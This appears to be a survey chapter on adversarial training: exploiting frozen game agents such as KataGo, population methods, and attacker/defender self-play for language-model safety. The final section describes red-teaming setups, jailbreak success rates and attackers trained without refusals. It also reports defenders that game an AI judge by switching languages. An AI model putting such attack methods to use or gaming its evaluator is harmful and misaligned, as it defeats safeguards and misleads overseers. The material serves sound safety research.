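In games, the adversary can be a policy trained by reinforcement learning to beat one frozen opponent. Its winnings give a lower bound on that opponent's exploitability. In games small enough to check, the bound is usually within a few per cent of the exact value, but in larger games it can be far too low. Trained adversaries have beaten Go programs much stronger than any human, including programs that had trained against earlier attacks. Training against a population of past opponents can prevent cycling, but it protects the learner only from strategies that the search can find.

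### A lower bound on exploitability

When one player's policy is fixed, the other player can treat it as part of the environment, so finding a best response becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A learned policy can win no more than a best response, so its winnings give a lower bound on exploitability.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores 1 point and a loss −1, the best response is to always play paper, which earns an average of 0.25 points per game. A partly trained adversary that plays paper 60 per cent of the time and each of the other moves 20 per cent earns only 0.10. If training stopped there, the estimate of the player's worst-case average loss would be 60 per cent too low.

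Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured this shortfall in games where the exact answer is available. Their adversary combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, during which it looks up how the frozen opponent would act. It uses the opponent's past actions to calculate the probability of each hidden hand. In seven small games, against roughly optimal opponents, it achieved between 94.9 and 99.9 per cent of the exact exploitability.

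They also compared it with local best response, an older method that looks a short way ahead and relies on a poker-specific rule of thumb. The table gives exploitability in two-player limit Texas hold'em, measured in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand.

| Opponent | Learned best response | Local best response | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
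| Always calls | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Plays at random | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

Accuracy on such simple opponents may not carry over to strong ones. Against a reproduction of Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit hold'em, the learned response won 1,259. In earlier work by other researchers, local best response won 4,020 against the original Slumbot, using the same four actions but having to check or call for the first two betting rounds. The learned response had no such restriction and could have played the same way, so if the reproduction plays like the original, it found less than a third of the known weakness. The image audits had the same warning sign, an adversary with more freedom doing worse than one with less.

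Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc, a very small poker game, a player that always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a player produced by a few rounds of an equilibrium-finding algorithm has an exploitability of 1.01. Timbers and colleagues found from their training curves that the second player was harder to exploit, so an attacker with little compute might beat only the first.

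### Go programs and the cyclic attack

Go is too large a game for anyone to calculate a player's exploitability exactly. Timbers and colleagues instead trained adversaries against two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move. The adversaries won about 20 per cent of games against one version and 40 per cent against the other. The more exploitable version won 77 per cent of the games between the two, so selecting a version by head-to-head results would have favoured the less robust player.

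Both estimates were much too low. When the team first trained the adversary against AlphaZero with almost no search, then increased the search in stages, the adversary's win rate rose to around 90 per cent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, report the same results as 90 per cent against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent against its full search. On either account, starting with an easier opponent uncovered failures that the direct attack had missed.

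Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see KataGo's weights. The adversary started from random weights, played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It played early versions of KataGo first, then later ones, and then versions with more search, moving on as its win rate improved.

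The first adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing in such positions, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

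Repeating the attack on the patched program produced a different adversary, which also beat the unpatched program. A visit is one step of KataGo's search, and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
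| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, but even at the lower end the adversary wins more often than not. More search helps, but it isn't a practical defence, because at 10 million visits KataGo takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

Training this adversary took about 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

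The weakness also appears in other Go programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman, even though its search still modelled their replies as KataGo's. People transferred the attack more successfully than the adversary did. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

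KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself. Idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, but in practice a program that plays only copies of itself trains only on the positions those copies reach. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that this limited exploration left KataGo with a way of judging groups of stones that fails when a group forms a ring.

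### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, increasing its total training compute by about 50 per cent, and it won 47 per cent of games against the new network at 4,096 visits.

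Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. The first, iterated adversarial training, had nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped improving, then froze it and trained the adversary again. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would still play ordinary Go well. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

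| Defence | New adversary | Visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Non-cyclic "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Last adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
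| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Separately trained cyclic adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones to set up the recapture of one, but the rule against repeating a position forbids that recapture. The adversary was trained with only 6 per cent as much compute as KataGo. Because this attack does not involve rings, a complete defence against cyclic attacks would still have left KataGo exploitable.

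All three defences failed, but more search made some of the new attacks much less effective. The separately trained adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won 4 per cent at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI, reports that the cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 per cent to 27 per cent at 65,536 visits. The defences therefore raised the compute needed for an attack but did not prevent attacks.

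Over the nine rounds, each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, given at least 16 visits, and each new adversary beat all the earlier versions of KataGo, so the two sides were not just cycling through old strategies. But the adversaries all relied on some form of the cyclic attack, varying the size of the rings and the stones inside them. A person can defend against all of these variations with the same idea, whereas KataGo's defence against one did not fully carry over to the next.

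The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the networks they had trained to beat, which made those networks look robust. But the last adversary, which trained for longer, beat all of those networks. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in local optima. Over the nine rounds, searching for adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defences.

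Tseng and colleagues found that the transformer still lost 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. This is evidence that the convolutional design did not cause the weakness. A mixed design may reduce the weakness. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that alternating convolutional and transformer layers greatly reduced the existing cyclic adversary's success rate from 70.44 per cent. But KataGo also became almost immune to that adversary, and then lost to a retrained one.

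### Rock-paper-scissors with a memory

In rock-paper-scissors, players who always train against each other's latest strategy cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new strategy is a best response to the previous one but loses to the next. Population methods avoid this cycle by training against a collection of strategies instead of only the latest one.

**Fictitious play**, which George Brown introduced in 1951, has each player choose the best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. Suppose both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors and keep their current move when another is equally good. They then play paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times and paper twelve times. The runs keep getting longer because the average shifts more slowly as the history grows.

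After 19 rounds, each player has played rock 10 times, paper 3 times and scissors 6 times. The best response to that mixture is paper, which earns $(10-6)/19$, or 0.21 points per game. After 976 rounds, the best response earns only 0.027. The averages approach the equilibrium of one third each, and they converge to an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. But the players' current moves never settle, and a best response to the current move always earns 1, so a designer must deploy the average strategy rather than the latest one.

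This guarantee fails when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. Martin and Sandholm note that fictitious play diverges in a classic three-action game devised by Lloyd Shapley.

**Double oracle** keeps a list of strategies for each player and solves the smaller game in which each player can choose only from their own list. In rock-paper-scissors, it works as follows.

1. Both lists contain only rock, so both players play rock. The best response is paper, which joins the lists.
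2. With rock and paper available, the equilibrium is for both players to play paper. The best response is scissors, which also joins the lists.
3. With all three moves available, the equilibrium is one third each. No response earns more than zero, so the method stops.

The method needs only two additions here. In a finite zero-sum game with exact best responses, it always ends at a Nash equilibrium, but it may first have to add nearly every strategy in the game.

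**Policy-space response oracles** (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, apply the same idea to games with too many strategies to list. The method keeps a list of trained policies, often neural networks. It simulates games between them to fill in a table of average results, and an algorithm turns the table into a mixture of opponents. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy against that mixture. If the mixture contains only the latest policy, the rock-paper-scissors cycle returns. An even mixture of all past policies gives a form of fictitious play, and using the table's equilibrium as the mixture gives double oracle.

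DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a **league** of opponents. Its main agents played against themselves and past players, playing more often against those that tended to beat them. One group of exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, while another looked for weaknesses in the whole league. Frozen copies of all these players joined the pool of opponents. If a main agent began to favour one strategy, an exploiter could learn to counter it, and a frozen copy of that exploiter would continue to counter the strategy later in training. Like the adversaries that beat KataGo, the exploiters didn't need to play well against anyone but their targets.

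### Approximate best responses

Double oracle stops when neither player has a better response, but training a neural network can show only that training found none. In *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2019) weaken the guarantee to account for this. A resource-bounded best response is at least as good as any other strategy the player can compute with its available resources. A resource-bounded Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies that neither player can improve on with such a response.

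If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the current mixtures and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the newly trained responses, the method stops when

$$u_1(s_1,\mu_2)+u_2(\mu_1,s_2)\le 0,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the players' average winnings. Oliehoek and colleagues proved that the mixtures then form a resource-bounded equilibrium. The method must eventually stop, because computers store weights with finite precision and so can represent only finitely many networks. That number is huge, so the proof gives no useful limit on training time.

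Suppose training in rock-paper-scissors can find rock and paper but never scissors. Double oracle then stops when both players play paper. This is a resource-bounded equilibrium, but a player who discovered scissors would win every game. Measured exploitability is zero, although true exploitability is 2, the maximum possible.

If each computed response is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible winnings, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by leaving the final mixture. But establishing how close a response is to the best is the same problem as measuring exploitability, which only exact calculation has solved. Adding strategies also doesn't steadily reduce the worst-case loss, because a new mixture is secure against more of the known strategies but may be more vulnerable to an unknown one.

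Mixtures still help with one kind of local optimum. A network that changes its weights gradually may have to get worse before it can reach a better strategy. A player with a mixture can instead give a small probability to a completely different network, so any better response the search finds can improve the mixture immediately. Oliehoek and colleagues tested the method on generative adversarial networks (GANs) with simple two-dimensional data, and the resulting mixtures were less exploitable than ordinary GANs. The guarantee does not depend on the networks' design, but these tests used very small networks.

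### Remembering responses without a league

Martin and Sandholm minimise exploitability directly instead of adding one opponent at a time. If $x$ contains all the players' strategies and $y$ a proposed replacement for each, the total gain from switching is

$$\phi(x,y)=\sum_i\big[u_i(y_i,x_{-i})-u_i(x)\big],$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone except player $i$. The maximum over $y$ is the exploitability of $x$. Following the gradients of $\phi$ for both $x$ and $y$ would bring back the cycling seen in the game $xy$.

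One of their two methods trains a network that takes $x$ as input and outputs the responses. In the game $xy$, where $y$ must be between −1 and 1, such a network can learn to output 1 for positive $x$ and −1 for negative $x$. When $x$ changes sign, the output changes without further training. When the players are themselves neural networks, the input has to include all their weights, so it quickly becomes very large.

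The other method keeps several candidate responses for each player, ten in the experiments, and uses whichever does best against the current $x$. In the same game, two candidates fixed at 1 and −1 are enough. If only the best candidate trained, the others might never become useful, so Martin and Sandholm train them all, giving more weight to those that currently rank higher.

Both methods converged in Shapley's game and in a three-player version of matching pennies, while the baselines diverged. They also converged fastest in two-player Kuhn poker, which has only a few decisions. These results support having the adversary remember earlier responses, but the games are tiny compared with Go. The learner also reduces only the exploitability that the trained responses reveal. It could in principle move towards strategies that the response network exploits poorly, just as image classifiers trained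 on one-step attacks learned to make those attacks weak.

### The challenge from policy gradients

Population methods became popular partly because researchers believed that ordinary self-play fails in games with hidden information, such as poker. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested that belief in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They predicted that generic policy gradient methods, which make actions more likely when those actions lead to better results than expected, would do at least as well as specialised methods. They were encouraged by results from magnetic mirror descent, which pulls the policy towards a reference policy.

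A comparison of algorithms in more than 7,000 training runs on five large games found that none of the specialised families of methods outperformed generic policy gradient methods. The specialised methods derived from fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimisation, which learns from how much better each alternative action would have done.

The study calculated exploitability exactly, so a weak adversary cannot explain the result, as it could in comparisons based on win rates or learned responses. But exact calculation is possible only in games much smaller than Go, and a population might be more useful in a game where one network can't easily learn all the necessary responses. The large number of runs also matters, because earlier comparisons of GAN losses had shown that unequal tuning can easily make one loss appear better than the others.

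There is some theoretical support for the simpler methods. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that, with one such method, some policy reached during training comes close to the equilibrium of a regularised game. This "best-iterate" guarantee does not extend to the last policy. As with magnetic mirror descent, the regularised equilibrium may still be exploitable in the original game.

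Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO and DeepNash as possible ways to make a Go program more robust. DeepNash relies on regularisation and learned to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a far larger game tree than Go. Tseng and colleagues tested neither method on Go, so the KataGo results don't show which would work better.

### Adversaries that design the environment

An adversary can also choose the world in which the learner acts, for example by designing a maze. If its only goal is to make the learner fail, it can build a maze with no exit, from which the learner learns nothing. The allowed set is too large here, and excluding every impossible maze by hand may be difficult.

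In 2020 Dennis and colleagues proposed a solution called PAIRED, which adds a second agent that works with the designer. The designer's reward is the second agent's score minus the learner's. If solving a maze earns 1, a maze with no exit gives the designer $0-0=0$ and a trivial one gives $1-1=0$. A maze that only the second agent can solve gives 1. The designer therefore looks for solvable mazes that the learner can't yet solve.

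The difference estimates the learner's regret, which is how far its score falls below the best possible score in that environment. At a Nash equilibrium of this game, the learner's policy minimises its highest regret over all the environments the designer can build. In practice the second agent is also imperfect, so the estimate is again a lower bound. A solvable maze that defeats both agents gives the designer no reward, just like an impossible one.

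Joint training of three networks is also unstable. The designer may place dozens of walls before it receives a single reward, which makes it hard to learn which walls mattered. It can also settle on a narrow range of mazes. In 2023 Mediratta and colleagues addressed several such problems by giving the designer a larger reward for varied choices and having the agents imitate each other so that neither fell too far behind. In tests on mazes and simulated car racing, PAIRED with these changes matched or exceeded methods that select and modify existing environments.

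*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which chooses opponents and environments in pairs for training, because an opponent may be dangerous only in some settings. It also describes MADRID, which searches for many different situations in which a trained agent fails, rather than a single worst one. MADRID needs no gradients and doesn't train an opponent, so it avoids much of the computation that the Go attacks required.

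An adversary can also be trained to block some of the moves normally available to a self-play agent, as in *When Actions Disappear* (2026). In versions of Leduc poker, the trained adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as random blocking in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training. This weakness differs from KataGo's, because the KataGo adversary could only make legal moves. How much this weakness matters depends on whether an agent could lose those moves in actual use.

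### Retraining against an unchanged opponent

When two players train in turn, the results may keep swinging because each player is reacting to the other, or because training runs can end with very different policies even against the same opponent. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping–Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (Bagunu, 2026) used a simple control to compare the two effects.

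In a simulation, two parties exchange a secret key as quantum signals. An attacker who intercepts a signal disturbs it, which raises the error rate the parties observe. The attacker learns which signals to intercept, and the detector learns to abort at an error rate between 8 and 12 per cent. They train in turn for twenty rounds, each against a frozen opponent. After every round, Bagunu recorded how often the detector caught a newly trained attacker.

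The detection rate swung as widely in the last ten rounds as in the first ten. Bagunu then froze the final detector and trained five new attackers against it, changing only the random seed. In the table, swing and spread are standard deviations in percentage points, and noise is the channel's error rate without an attack.

| Attacker's learning rule | Channel noise | Swing over the last ten rounds | Spread against a frozen detector |
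|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1% | 15.8 | 38.6 |
| Q-learning | 3% | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| SARSA | 3% | 17.5 | 8.3 |
| Double Q-learning | 1% | 30.9 | 23.6 |
| Double Q-learning | 3% | 27.0 | 35.5 |

In four of the five cases, retraining against an unchanged detector produced a spread similar to the swings or larger. Differences between training runs could therefore explain most of what looked like the two sides reacting to each other. For SARSA, the spread was only about half the swing, so a real reaction is more plausible. But five runs give a very rough estimate, and the measured spread of 8.3 points is compatible with a true spread of over 20.

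The result for the detector was similar. Between 18 and 39 per cent of its relevant decisions changed from one round to the next, while detectors trained separately against one frozen attacker differed from one another on 19 to 60 per cent of these decisions.

If the players took turns gaining the advantage, a high detection rate would tend to be followed by a low one. At 3 per cent noise, the correlation between detection rates in successive rounds was between −0.27 and −0.33, compared with about −0.05 expected from chance. At 1 per cent noise, it was indistinguishable from chance. These results are some evidence that the advantage did alternate at the higher noise level, in addition to the variation between runs.

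Bagunu concludes that the contest does not settle and that a more capable detector would probably not change this. The control supports a narrower conclusion, because unreliable training would make the results swing even if the game had a stable solution. Both players store their learned values in simple tables. Bagunu acknowledges that training the players in turns, or the coarse way the detector receives rewards, may contribute to the instability.

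The spread also affects how to measure exploitability. Against one frozen detector, the five Q-learning attackers at 1 per cent noise had an average detection rate of 22.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 38.6 points, so some must have been far more successful than others. Because exploitability depends on the best response rather than the average one, a tester should train several attackers against each frozen detector and use the result of the most successful. This gives a tighter lower bound that is less affected by a single unlucky run.

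## Training attacking and defending language models together

When both players are language models, the attacker writes requests meant to make the defender misbehave, and a judge, usually another model, decides whether the attack succeeded. Three research groups have trained small defenders this way, and all three made them considerably harder to attack on standard tests. But an attacker that is rewarded only for success gradually settles on a few similar attacks. In one experiment over 24 attacker updates, training the defender at the same time delayed this narrowing but did not prevent it.

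### One round of training

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a system called Self-RedTeam in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. One round goes as follows.

1. Draw a seed request. Half the seeds are harmful, and half are harmless requests worded much like harmful ones.
2. The attacker rewrites the seed, keeping its intent but disguising it. A harmful request should look innocent, and a harmless one suspicious.
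3. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it.
4. A judge labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. The labels determine each player's reward, and training updates both players.

Training includes harmless seeds because a defender that faced only harmful requests could win by refusing everything. Other training methods do produce such defenders. Liu and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, after latent adversarial training, in which the adversary alters the model's internal activations instead of its input. The model almost never gave harmful answers, but it also rarely answered the harmless requests in the test XSTest, which only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a Linux computer. It answered 0.4 per cent of them, compared with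 92.4 per cent for the original model.

### Learning from groups and from pairs

Because text is discrete, both players learn by trial and error. In policy-gradient training, a model writes several texts, the judge scores them, and training makes the texts that scored better than expected more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) takes its expectation from a group of texts written for the same seed. If text $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

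$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in a text with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. A KL penalty pulls the model towards a reference model, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability very far in one update.

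Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks for one seed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two succeed, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so each success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards give no gradient. When each attack has a 1 per cent chance of success, all 16 fail in 85 per cent of groups, so a weak attacker learns very slowly.

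Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs. The judge picks a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, and the model $\pi$ minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The formula follows from the closed-form best response under a KL penalty, which implies that the reward of a text $y$ is $\beta\ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))+\beta\ln Z$. Nobody can compute the term with $Z$, but it is the same for both texts, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. DPO also assumes that the judge prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r_w-r_l)$. Training can then fit the model directly to the judge's choices without any scores. The pairs don't have to come from the current model, whereas GRPO needs texts written by the current model or a very recent version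 of it.

### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, a single set of weights plays both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. The defender receives a fixed reward for a harmless answer and an equal penalty for a harmful one. It also receives a reward for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and a penalty for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward for the outcome is the negative of the defender's, so this part of the game is zero-sum. The shared weights receive opposing signals, and Liu and colleagues, who used a policy-gradient method similar to GRPO, found it essential to normalise the advantages separately for each role.

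They also proved that if the players reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe according to the judge. Suppose the judge's reward runs from −1 to 1, with negative values for unsafe answers and zero for a plain refusal. The defender could refuse everything and earn zero, so at equilibrium its average reward is at least zero. If some prompt gave the defender a negative reward, the attacker could gain by switching to that prompt and pushing the average below zero. Neither player can gain by switching at an equilibrium, so there is no such prompt.

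The proof depends on the zero reward for a refusal, and it guarantees safety only as far as the judge is right. If the defender samples its answers, the proof limits only the average reward for each prompt, so some answers could still be harmful. The rewards used in training also differ from those in the theorem. The attacker earns a bonus for keeping the seed's intent, so it might pass up a dangerous prompt that would lose the bonus, and the proof no longer rules out such a prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach.

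The experiments give some support for training the attacker as well. Liu and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, by self-play and another on a fixed set of attacks. Attacks from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded 37.2 per cent of the time against the self-play version and 50.5 per cent against the other. Attacks from DAN, a set of jailbreaks gathered from the internet, succeeded about equally often against the two versions, at 10.6 and 10.4 per cent respectively.

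Both had also trained on ordinary conversations. Without that training, self-play lowered the DAN figure to 4.0 per cent, but the model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent. Training on ordinary conversations therefore kept the model more helpful but reduced the gain in safety. An attack planned over several turns of conversation still succeeded against the final version 66 per cent of the time, down from 76 per cent before training.

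Each role reasons privately before it writes, which helped reduce over-refusal. Without private reasoning, the self-play version of Llama 3.1 8B answered only 52.8 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. With both private reasoning and the conversation training, it answered 93.6 per cent.

### AdvGame and the gibberish problem

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained the attacker and defender as separate models. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. A safety-trained attacker, however, may refuse to attack, so for their Llama experiments they used an attacker whose tendency to refuse had already been removed.

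Their system, AdvGame, also abandons the zero-sum reward. In a zero-sum game the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, and one easy way to make a language model do badly is to confuse it into writing gibberish. Gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection, which here means a safe answer on a related subject. An attacker that learns this trick has no reason to look for real safety failures. Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker for making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other:

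| Seed request | The defender earns reward for | The attacker earns reward for |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | deflecting | getting a compliant answer |
| Harmless | complying | getting a deflection |

Both the attacker and the defender now get low scores for gibberish. The attacker could still exploit the scoring by turning the seed into a different request, so a faithfulness check ranks any attack that changes the seed's meaning below one that keeps it.

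For each seed, the attacker writes two attacks and the defender writes two answers to each. The judge picks the better answer to each attack, which gives the defender its training pairs. The judge then compares the two attacks using the defender's better answer to each, so an attack gets no credit for a mistake the defender made only in its worse answer. Both players are trained with DPO. Each player generates its texts using a moving average of its recent weights, and training on these texts updates its current weights. Each player therefore trains against an opponent that changes slowly.

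Paulus and colleagues argue that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium. With the KL penalty, the defender has exactly one best answer distribution for each attack, regardless of the attacker's strategy, and the attacker has one best response to those distributions. But the argument assumes that the defender's answer can depend on whether the seed was harmful, which the real defender can't see. If the same text could come from both harmful and harmless seeds, the best answer would depend on how often the attacker used it for each. The faithfulness check should make such texts rare. The argument also doesn't cover the search over a network's weights.

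On Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame did well against attacks that adapt to the defender. PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises its prompt, succeeded 45.0 per cent of the time against the original model and 7.2 per cent after training. TAP's success rate fell from 48.8 to 10.0 per cent. The rate for greedy coordinate gradient, which produces random-looking text, fell only from 61.6 to 25.3 per cent, slightly worse than the 23.4 per cent with Self-RedTeam. The KL penalty keeps AdvGame's attacker close to readable language, so the defender had not trained on such text. Paulus and colleagues ran these attacks with default settings, and attacks that outsiders designed for particular defences have usually succeeded much more often.

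The results for Llama 3.1 8B were more mixed. Attack success on DAN fell only from 49.3 to 42.0 per cent, and the model answered 69.9 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.8 per cent. Harmless seeds reduce the incentive to refuse everything, but they don't guarantee that a defender stays helpful.

### Which parts of AdvGame mattered

Paulus and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and measured the attack success rate against the resulting Qwen2.5-7B defender.

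| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns the output format but not to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Current weights write the texts, without averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| GRPO, with separate scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

HarmBench is a standard collection of harmful requests, which the test here combines with jailbreaks prepared in advance. Training the attacker made almost no difference on HarmBench, though it roughly halved the rate of successful attacks on WildJailbreak. Averaging the weights and using a pairwise judge made more difference on all three tests. The method's main idea is an adversary that keeps learning, but much of the measured benefit came from steadier training and a judge that was harder to fool.

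The version with separate scores looked better during training because both players earned higher rewards, but Paulus and colleagues suspect that the players had learned to exploit the judge. A score has no fixed meaning, so a model can raise it by adding features that the judge rewards but that don't improve the answer. Language models judge more reliably when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately.

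GRPO was unstable in these experiments. The players' rewards fluctuated widely, and the defender's reward declined on held-out requests. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model learning from its own latest texts may overfit to recent changes, which averaging smooths out. But the GRPO version also used a different judge. DPO with separate scores did about as badly as GRPO on HarmBench, and DPO without averaging did worse than GRPO on two of the three tests, so the algorithm may explain little of the gap. Paulus and colleagues say that better tuning or rewards might help GRPO.

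### AdvGRPO and the balance between the players

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, made GRPO work in this setting. They found that if both players start untrained, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Nearly all attacks then fail, so many groups have uniform rewards, from which neither player can learn much. Their system, AdvGRPO, therefore trains the attacker alone first, against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The two players then take turns, each training for ten steps while the other stays fixed.

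An attacker still needs this preparation after its refusals have been removed, because removing them does not teach it how to attack. A Llama model with its refusals removed succeeded on 14.1 per cent of test requests against GPT-4.1 with a single message, while a trained Qwen2.5-7B attacker succeeded on 72.5 per cent.

The attacker receives one reward for how fully the defender's answer meets the harmful goal and another for the quality of the attack, including whether it preserves that goal and makes sense. The second reward discourages nonsense and lets the attacker learn even while its attacks fail. The defender receives a reward for resisting harmful requests and answering harmless ones helpfully.

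Adding the attacker's two rewards together before computing the advantage can drown one of them out. Take four attacks with these scores:

| Attack | Success score | Quality score | Advantage from the sum | Advantage after separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.41 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.74 | −0.95 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.70 | −1.05 | −1.41 |

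The quality scores vary so little that they barely affect the sum of the raw rewards. AdvGRPO puts each reward on the same scale within the group before adding them, so quality counts as much as success. But a difference of 0.04 may be only noise in the judge's scoring, and normalisation gives it as much weight as a difference of 0.8.

Some failures needed fixed rules. The attacker sometimes answered the harmful request instead of writing an attack, so it scores zero for quality if its text contains typical signs of an answer, such as code blocks. The defender could evade the judge by switching languages, so it gets no reward if more than 30 per cent of the letters in its answer to an English request are non-Latin.

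Bullwinkel and colleagues removed one component at a time and trained each version three times. Without the attacker's preparation, the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8 to 32.1 per cent, and without separate normalisation it rose to 30.4. But the standard deviations between runs were 16.9 and 14.9 points, so three runs can't establish either difference. The evidence for preparing the attacker is somewhat better on HarmBench, where the rate rose from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent with a spread of less than two points. Training remained stable in every version, so the trouble that Paulus and colleagues had with GRPO can be avoided.

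### Comparing the three defenders

All three groups trained Qwen2.5-7B as a defender, but each tested it differently. The table shows attack success rates, except in the last column, which shows the share of harmless requests the model answered.

| Tests run for | Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 27.8% | 86.4% | 39.0% | 30.3% | 94.8% |
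| Self-RedTeam | Self-RedTeam | 16.1% | 48.9% | 22.2% | 17.9% | 96.0% |
| AdvGame | Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% | 82.4% |
| AdvGame | Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO | Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
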